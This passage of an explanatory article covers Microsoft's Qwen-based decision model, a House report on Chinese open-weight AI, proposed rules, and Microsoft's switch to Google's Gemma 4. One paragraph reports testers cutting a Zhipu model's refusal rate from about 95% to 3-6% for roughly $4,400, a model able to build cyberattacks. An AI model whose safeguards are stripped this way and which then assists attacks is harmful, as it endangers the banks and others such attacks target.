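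The accusation is against companies and doesn't establish that any particular model contains distilled material. Alibaba released Qwen3.5-9B about half a year before the advisory and has not disclosed enough about its training for outsiders to check. If the model did learn from GPT's answers, Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's competing decision service, would be selling a product partly derived from OpenAI's work.

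That would be awkward for Microsoft, but not clearly a breach of anything, since it downloaded published weights under a standard licence. The consequences are more likely to be political. Microsoft promotes its own models as free of distillation, yet it chose Alibaba as a supplier a month after American security agencies publicly accused Alibaba of distillation on an industrial scale.

### What the House chairmen found

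The Republican chairmen of the two committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, began their investigation on 29 April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and extended it to DoorDash in July. They asked the first two companies how they chose their models and what contact they had with Chinese developers, according to Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The committees also held classified briefings and closed meetings with federal agencies, companies and academics.

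They published their 50-page report on 20 November. It has five main findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
- Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and performance, and no American alternative matches the combination.
- Much of the apparent Chinese progress comes from distilling American models, and American firms help by selling training data.
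- China distributes free models deliberately to create dependence, and has begun to charge for some uses.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may not reveal them.

The evidence for widespread use is solid, because much of it comes from the companies' own documents and answers. The claim about American suppliers is less certain. Bot Mutiny notes that it rests partly on a Forbes report, which the committees did not confirm, that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories. If the claim is right, Chinese laboratories also depend on American companies.

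The companies gave mixed answers about how much they depend on Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Customers would probably find Microsoft-Decision-1 relatively easy to replace, because a rival service accepts nearly the same requests.

The committees also changed their emphasis on data. In April, the chairmen warned Airbnb that relying on Chinese technology could expose sensitive prompts, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. IANS reports that by November they accepted that user data is much less likely to go straight to China if a company hosts the models on American servers. That conclusion also applies to a product that runs on Microsoft's servers.

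Much of the report's most alarming evidence has little to do with American companies adopting these models. The latest model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and testers cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The committees also describe attacks on South Korean banks by someone who used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. A ban on American business use would not reduce these serious dangers, because criminals can download the same weights whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen to answer its guests.

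A Chinese army tender in July required bidders to integrate DeepSeek into a cyber training facility, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers. These examples show that the army finds the models useful, but not that an American company helps the army by running a copy of one.

The report's case studies, which the committees call "illustrative, not exhaustive", do not include Microsoft, and the accounts by Bot Mutiny and IANS do not mention the company. Microsoft's decision model would have fitted the report's argument well, because the chairmen worry that developers can adapt and rename a Chinese model until nobody recognises it, and one of the largest suppliers of software to the American government had put its own name on a version of Qwen. But Microsoft had openly named the base model, as the chairmen want companies to do.

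### Which rules exist and which are proposals

Some government departments have banned Chinese models such as DeepSeek for their own use, but no rule prohibits American companies from adopting them, according to a July 2026 CNBC report quoted on Slashdot. The measures officials discussed in November were still meant to discourage use without forbidding it.

The House report makes 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*). The committees would also keep the models out of federal systems, with a narrow process for exceptions. They also recommend an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. A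 committee report has no legal force, so agencies or Congress would have to act on it.

An older bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, has a similar aim. Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced it in June 2025. According to the government technology publication MeriTalk, it would stop federal agencies from buying or using models created by companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party unless they obtained special approval. In September 2026, Congress advanced a separate bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

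The Trump administration has considered a lighter measure. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, carried by ChinaTechNews, 2026). It was unclear in November whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. The Chinese embassy objected that politicizing trade and technology would hold back AI development worldwide, according to 商傳媒.

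None of these proposals clearly settles whether a derived model counts as Chinese:

| Measure | Status | Would it reach Microsoft-Decision-1? |
|---|---|---|
| Some departments' bans on Chinese models | In force | Depends on each ban's wording |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Introduced in 2025 | Unclear, because Alibaba created the base and Microsoft the product |
| Trade restrictions on Chinese AI laboratories | The Commerce Department studied them in 2025 | Probably not for weights already downloaded |
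| Disclosure on company websites | Under discussion | Only if "use" includes derived models |
| Bar on federal systems, contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Recommended by the two committees | Probably, given the chairmen's concern about renamed models |

The trade restrictions would put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The list mainly restricts what others may export to a listed company, though ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes listing as a way to cut off American access to the laboratories' technology. Zhipu is already on the list, and anyone can still download its newest model.

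A bar on "federal contract work" could extend to models used only in testing. Microsoft's Copilot team has used Microsoft-Decision-1 to grade chat and agent responses. If a federal agency buys Copilot, an official would have to decide whether testing the product with a model built on Chinese weights counts as contract work. A narrow rule would cover only models that process the agency's own requests, while a broad one could force Microsoft to track every model its engineers use.

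Ancestry is also hard to define. If a rule covered any model containing weights first trained in China, a developer could still train an American model on millions of Qwen's answers, which would pass on some of Qwen's behaviour but none of its weights. If the rule covered that as well, companies would have to document the source of all their synthetic data, and few of them publish this now.

A disclosure rule would require almost nothing more of Microsoft for this product, since it has already named the base model. The burden would be on its customers, who may not know what is inside the services they buy. A bill of materials would help them. If it listed the product, the base model and the base model's developer, a purchasing manager could also see that Qwen comes from Alibaba, which Microsoft's posts left out.

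### Dependence, security and the freedom to switch

The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American policy institute, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

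The comparison is weaker for a model like Microsoft's than for a mobile phone tower. A carrier depends on its supplier for repairs, spare parts and software updates, and an update can introduce new faults or surveillance. Alibaba cannot change Microsoft's copy of Qwen3.5-9B, switch it off or use it for eavesdropping. Replacing it would mean training and testing another model, but no work on physical equipment.

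In another respect, the comparison understates the problem. Officials running the federal programme to remove Huawei equipment knew what to look for, and an inspector can identify a Huawei radio by sight. But a Qwen model inside a renamed product leaves no visible trace.

Supporters of open weights answer the security concern by pointing out that anyone can examine the weights. This is an advantage over Jev or GPT, whose weights are private. Hirundo was able to change the Qwen part of several decision models, and without that it could not have measured how much of their political slant came from Qwen. But inspection can't yet reliably find planted behaviour, and Microsoft's customers can inspect only Alibaba's original weights, not the model they use.

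Influence is a better reason for concern than spying, at least for a scorer running on American servers. If about two-thirds of decision models share a base, they are likely to share some of its mistakes. Suppose three social networks screen posts with decision models from different vendors, all built on Qwen. If one network removes a borderline post about Hong Kong, the others are then more likely to remove it too. Relying this heavily on one base model would be unhealthy even if Alibaba were an American company.

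A single company's ability to switch models doesn't fully answer the chairmen's concern about dependence. Each firm can leave Qwen only if a comparable model is available, and investors have little reason to fund an American open model while Chinese companies give theirs away. If China then stopped publishing its best models, American companies would keep their old weights but fall behind Chinese rivals with newer ones. This is the most serious form of the argument, because no licence can guarantee future releases.

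A ban alone would not solve that problem, and it would raise costs for the companies that now use Chinese models before a replacement was ready. The chairmen seem to recognise this, since they also asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use their products. Both steps would make switching easier whether or not Congress restricts Chinese models. The chairmen made the request hours after Trump returned from a notably friendly meeting with President Xi in Shenzhen, and that meeting may make a ban less likely for now.

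Microsoft used this freedom to switch. On the day of the launch, it announced plans to change the base model, and 40 days later, two days before the House report came out, it introduced a successor built on American weights.

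## How Microsoft replaced Qwen with Google's Gemma 4

Microsoft made Microsoft-Decision-1.1 generally available on 18 November 2026, during its Ignite conference. Microsoft identifies the new base model as "Gemma 4 26B A4", an open-weight model from Google. It added specialised training for decisions and a custom inference engine, the software that runs a model on a server. Customers can use the model through Foundry, OpenRouter and the web platform Vercel.

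Microsoft replaced the entire base model between versions 1 and 1.1. A customer who sees only the small change in version number could easily assume that old settings still fit.

### What "26B A4" means

Google Cloud lists the model under its full name, *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*. "26B" is the total number of weights in billions, "A4B" is the number active for each token, and "IT" stands for instruction-tuned. The exact figures are 25.2 billion and 3.8 billion, according to Microsoft's *FW-Gemma-4-26B-A4B-IT*, the catalogue entry for a copy that Fireworks hosts. Microsoft's shortened name omits "IT", so it doesn't show whether the company started from the instruction-tuned version. It is also unclear whether Microsoft started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen.

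The gap between the two numbers comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router computes a score for every expert from the token's list of numbers $x$. The layer then runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

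Here $T$ is the set of chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is its share, which the softmax formula can produce from the router's scores. If the router picks two experts with scores of 2 and 1, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. The model doesn't run the other experts for that token, though it may run them for the next one.

Gemma 4 has the same Apache 2.0 licence as Qwen3.5-9B, so Microsoft has the same rights to both models. Google released earlier Gemma families under more restrictive terms, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* reports. Microsoft also knew the model already, having offered the Gemma 4 family to Foundry customers since April, as *Gemma 4 now available in Microsoft Foundry* (vaidyas, 2026) announced.

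| | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Alibaba | Google |
| Total weights | About 9 billion | 25.2 billion |
| Weights used per token | All | 3.8 billion |
| Input | Text and images | Text and images |
| Longest input | 262,144 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
| Languages | 201 languages and dialects | More than 140 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

### Why the larger model can be faster

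Each active weight takes about two arithmetic operations per token. Qwen3.5-9B needs about 14 billion operations for each token it reads, and Gemma needs at most 7.6 billion, roughly half as many.

Gemma pays for this in memory. At two bytes per weight it takes up about 50 gigabytes, against 19 for Qwen. The tokens of one request go to different experts, so the server has to keep all of them ready and usually reads nearly all of them from memory on each pass. An Nvidia H100 processor needs about 15 milliseconds to read 50 gigabytes, however short the request. A rough estimate for one H100 at 40% of its top speed, leaving out the comparisons between tokens, looks like this:

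| Tokens processed together | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 ms | Up to 15 ms |
| 1,000 | 35 ms | 19 ms |
| 10,000 | 350 ms | 190 ms |

On these assumptions, Qwen would be faster than Gemma for a single request of less than about 400 tokens, and many support tickets are that short. On a busy service, a custom inference engine can avoid Gemma's disadvantage by processing several customers' requests together, so that it reads the weights once for all of them. It can also halve the reading time by storing each weight in one byte instead of two.

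Microsoft reports that the new model is more than twice as fast as the old one. The new model needs less arithmetic, which explains a speedup of about 1.8 times, and the engine may account for the rest.

If the claim is based on the same kind of measurement as the original 85 milliseconds, the new median is below 43. For a customer whose software runs in the same cloud region, 20 decisions that each depend on the previous one would then take about 0.85 seconds instead of 1.7. Over the network, most of the delay comes from outside the model, so cutting 42 milliseconds from the 459 that JevBench measured for the first version would reduce the total by only 9%.

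### What carries over and what Microsoft had to redo

Microsoft could keep its training examples and test questions because they are text that any language model can process. Each training example has a passage, a question, a list of options and the right answer. The interface can also stay the same, as long as Microsoft's software still accepts the same requests. A program in Foundry calls the model by a deployment name that the customer chose, so switching can be as simple as changing that name.

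The training that turned Qwen into a scorer doesn't transfer to Gemma, because a weight has meaning only in combination with the weights around it. Even a small LoRA adapter would be useless in Gemma, since it corrects specific weight matrices in Qwen. A scoring head trained on Qwen's final hidden states would also produce nonsense from Gemma's. If Microsoft reads the logits of option labels instead, it has to check that each label is still a single token in Gemma's vocabulary.

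A mixture of experts also makes training harder to plan. If the router sends each token to a tenth of the experts, a dataset of 10 million tokens gives the average expert only about a million to learn from, and experts that handle rare requests get far fewer. A developer can use more data, or leave the experts unchanged and train only the parts that every token passes through.

Microsoft then had to refit any correction of the probabilities, since a temperature chosen for Qwen's logits may not suit Gemma's. It also needed to repeat the tests of safety, languages and stability under rewording. Customers need to revise their budgets slightly because Gemma divides text into tokens differently. A ticket that was 500 tokens might now be 480 or 550. At 550 tokens each, a million tickets would cost $23.10 instead of $21 at the same price per token.

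Customers also have to repeat some of their own work, especially setting cutoffs. In the earlier example, a review costs the company $2, a mistake costs $40, and automation saves money when true accuracy is above 95%. Suppose the old model was right 95% of the time when its probability was 0.98, so the company set its cutoff there. The new model is better calibrated and is right 95% of the time when its probability is 0.95. If 800 of 10,000 tickets now fall between 0.95 and 0.98, with an average of 0.965, the old cutoff sends them all to people at a cost of $1,600. Automating them would have cost $1,120 in mistakes, so the company wastes $480 with no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

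Overconfidence does more damage than underconfidence. If the new model were overconfident on this company's tickets and the old one was not, the old cutoff would let more mistakes through.

A cheap way to compare the models' accuracy is to run both on the same tickets for a week. Scoring 10,000 tickets a second time costs about 21 cents. When the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect which is more accurate. Checking 400 disagreements would cost $800. If the new model is right on 250 of them and the old one on 120, the new model is more accurate by 130 tickets in 10,000, or 1.3 percentage points. Setting a cutoff requires more labels, from cases near the cutoff.

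One such check may not be enough. According to an unofficial copy of OpenRouter's model list, Microsoft updates the weights of Microsoft-Decision-1 "continually" while the format of requests and replies stays the same. If so, the probabilities could shift even for customers who never change version, and a company that relies on a cutoff should rerun a fixed set of labelled cases every month or so.

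### What Microsoft reports about the new model

Microsoft-Decision-1.1 averaged 78.8% accuracy on 102 benchmarks with more than 385,000 questions, and it led in seven of nine categories of ability. Microsoft kept the questions out of its own training but, as with Qwen, can't guarantee that the base model wasn't trained on them.

The first version averaged 83.5%, but Srivastava reported that figure for a different set of 36 benchmarks, so the new model's lower average does not mean it is worse. If the 102 benchmarks include those 36, all count equally, and the new model matches the old one's average on those 36, it would average 76.2% on the other 66, and the drop would come entirely from harder questions.

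The 78.8% average also can't be used to confirm Microsoft's statement that accuracy has improved, because that requires both models' scores on the same questions and the summary of the results gives only the new model's average. The new model's lead in seven categories is hard to use without knowing the size of the lead, the competitors and the two categories where another model did better. A company whose work falls into one of those two categories might be better off with a different model.

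The new model accepts images, which the first version did not. A support service can send it a customer's screenshot of an error page and ask which team should handle the problem. The retailer with photographs of damaged parcels no longer needs a second model to describe them. Microsoft's averages don't separate images from text, so businesses using the model should test it on each.

The price for processing anywhere in the world remains $0.042 per million input tokens. Keeping the processing within a region costs a little more:

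| Where processing takes place | Price per million input tokens | A million decisions of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (Global Standard) | $0.042 | $21 |
| United States | $0.046 | $23 |
| European Union | $0.050 | $25 |
| Asia-Pacific | $0.050 | $25 |

For a European hospital, four dollars per million decisions is a trivial sum to pay for keeping patients' data in the region.

There is still little independent evidence on the new version. Microsoft's entry was already in Artificial Analysis's Decision Index on 17 November, a day before the release, so it was presumably for the first version. Other decision models built on Gemma 4 give a better indication. Le Fil IA's *Baseten lance Bison-1 et Groundhog-1* (2026) reports that the cloud company Baseten released two that week, bison-1 and groundhog-1. Bison-1, which uses all of its 31 billion weights for every token, ranked first among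 19 models on the same index with a score of 76.

Groundhog-1 is closer to Microsoft's product. It has 26 billion weights, about 4 billion of them active, so it seems to start from the same Gemma model. It had no official score on the index, but Baseten expected it to match an earlier Baseten model that scored 71. On a test of memory over very long inputs, it scored 77.4, against 84.8 for bison-1. Using less computation per token may reduce accuracy somewhat, at least on long inputs. These figures come from Le Fil IA, whose articles AI agents write and no person reads before publication, so they deserve some caution.

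### Why the base changed

Microsoft gave no reason for leaving Qwen when it announced the new version. Speed is an obvious possible reason, since Microsoft emphasises it and Gemma's mixture-of-experts design helps to provide it, but Microsoft could have had a faster model without changing supplier. Alibaba also makes mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses about three billion weights per token, slightly fewer than Gemma.

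Image support is a weak explanation for the switch for the same reason. Qwen3.5-9B can also process images, but Microsoft chose not to offer this in the first version. The company had a commercial reason to add image support, because OpenAI's competing service already accepted images.

Microsoft may have chosen Gemma because it made a better scorer. A company with training data and tests can try several base models and keep the best, and Baseten's results suggest that Gemma 4 would do well in such a comparison. Gemma doesn't appear to have an advantage in general ability, though. The Decoder reports that the Gemma model scored 79.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 80.6%, a difference of about three questions. Long written reasoning improves scores on that test, so it is a poor guide to how either model scores options in a single pass.

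Politics, unlike speed or images, would explain why Microsoft left Alibaba altogether instead of picking another of its models. The House was already investigating Chinese models, and a supplier to the federal government has good reason to avoid the issue. But the timing proves little, because Microsoft had announced on the day of the first launch that it would change the base. One day before the new version appeared, it also put the Qwen-based model into another of its products, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were in a hurry to remove Chinese weights.

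The most plausible explanation, though still a guess, is that Microsoft wanted a faster model that could handle images and, with several suitable ones available, preferred one whose origin customers wouldn't question.

Some of Qwen's influence may also remain after the change of base model. If a Qwen model generated the synthetic data for the first version and Microsoft reused that data, version 1.1 could have picked up some of Qwen's tendencies. Customers worried about political slant should test 1.1 with the same matched pairs of requests they use on its predecessor.

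### The promised MAI and OpenAI versions

Microsoft used Google's model before either of the two families it had named at the first launch, its own MAI and OpenAI's. Microsoft's catalogue listed no MAI decision model in late October, and no MAI or OpenAI version of Microsoft-Decision appears to have come out by early December.

Microsoft had its own models, and Dotson (2026) reported in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* that it introduced more on 17 November. But they may be too large for this product. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which Microsoft designed for fast and cheap coding help, uses 5 billion of its 138 billion weights per token, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card*. It would need only about 30% more arithmetic per token than Gemma. But at two bytes per weight it needs 276 gigabytes of memory, or at least four H100 processors, while Gemma fits on one. Because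 the product earns only $21 per million short decisions, using that much hardware would be profitable only with enough customers to keep all four processors busy.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, has almost the same proportions as Gemma, with 21 billion weights, 3.6 billion of them active, but it accepts only text. If Microsoft considered it, wanting to support image input would have been a good reason to choose Gemma instead.

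### Where the Qwen-based model is still in use

Microsoft kept the first version available when it released the second. On 17 November it announced a public preview of decision steps in Logic Apps, its tool for automating business processes. Microsoft says these steps use Microsoft-Decision-1. A customer might add a step that estimates the probability that an email requests a refund, then a condition that sends the email to the refunds queue if that probability is high enough.

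Microsoft manages the model in Logic Apps, so customers don't deploy or choose it, but they still set the cutoffs. If Microsoft moves the service to the Gemma-based version, the same emails will get different probabilities and some will take a different path, even though the customer has changed nothing. Customers need notice of such a change in time to test their workflows.

Microsoft offers both the first version and 1.1 as judges in Foundry Evaluations. Kim and Qardahji published their results on 18 November, the day Microsoft released 1.1, but those results cover only the Qwen-based model. A team that switches from one judge to the other during a project could mistake a stricter judge for a worse chatbot, so it should score the chatbot's earlier responses again with 1.1 before comparing results.

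A company that wants no Chinese weights in its systems therefore has to select version 1.1 in the catalogue and also check its Logic Apps workflows and the judges its testers use. One department could be sorting complaints with Gemma while another sorts the same kind with Qwen.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a retirement date for the first version when it introduced the second. It publishes retirement schedules for Foundry models separately, and customers can check them before building anything new on Microsoft-Decision-1.

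### OpenAI's service on the same platform

Microsoft added OpenAI's Decisions API to Foundry on 22 October, giving customers another way to avoid a Chinese base model. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026), the API evaluates text, images and structured data. Microsoft's own decision model could not evaluate images such as screenshots until almost four weeks later.

The two services do much the same job, but OpenAI's uses a different address and different names for the question types in its requests. A company that moves to it therefore has to rewrite part of its software, whereas the move from Microsoft-Decision-1 to 1.1 stays within one product. Microsoft earns money from either choice. Its *From model choice to your durable advantage* (2026), published the day before the Gemma-based version, puts the freedom to choose a model for each task first among its customers'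 priorities.
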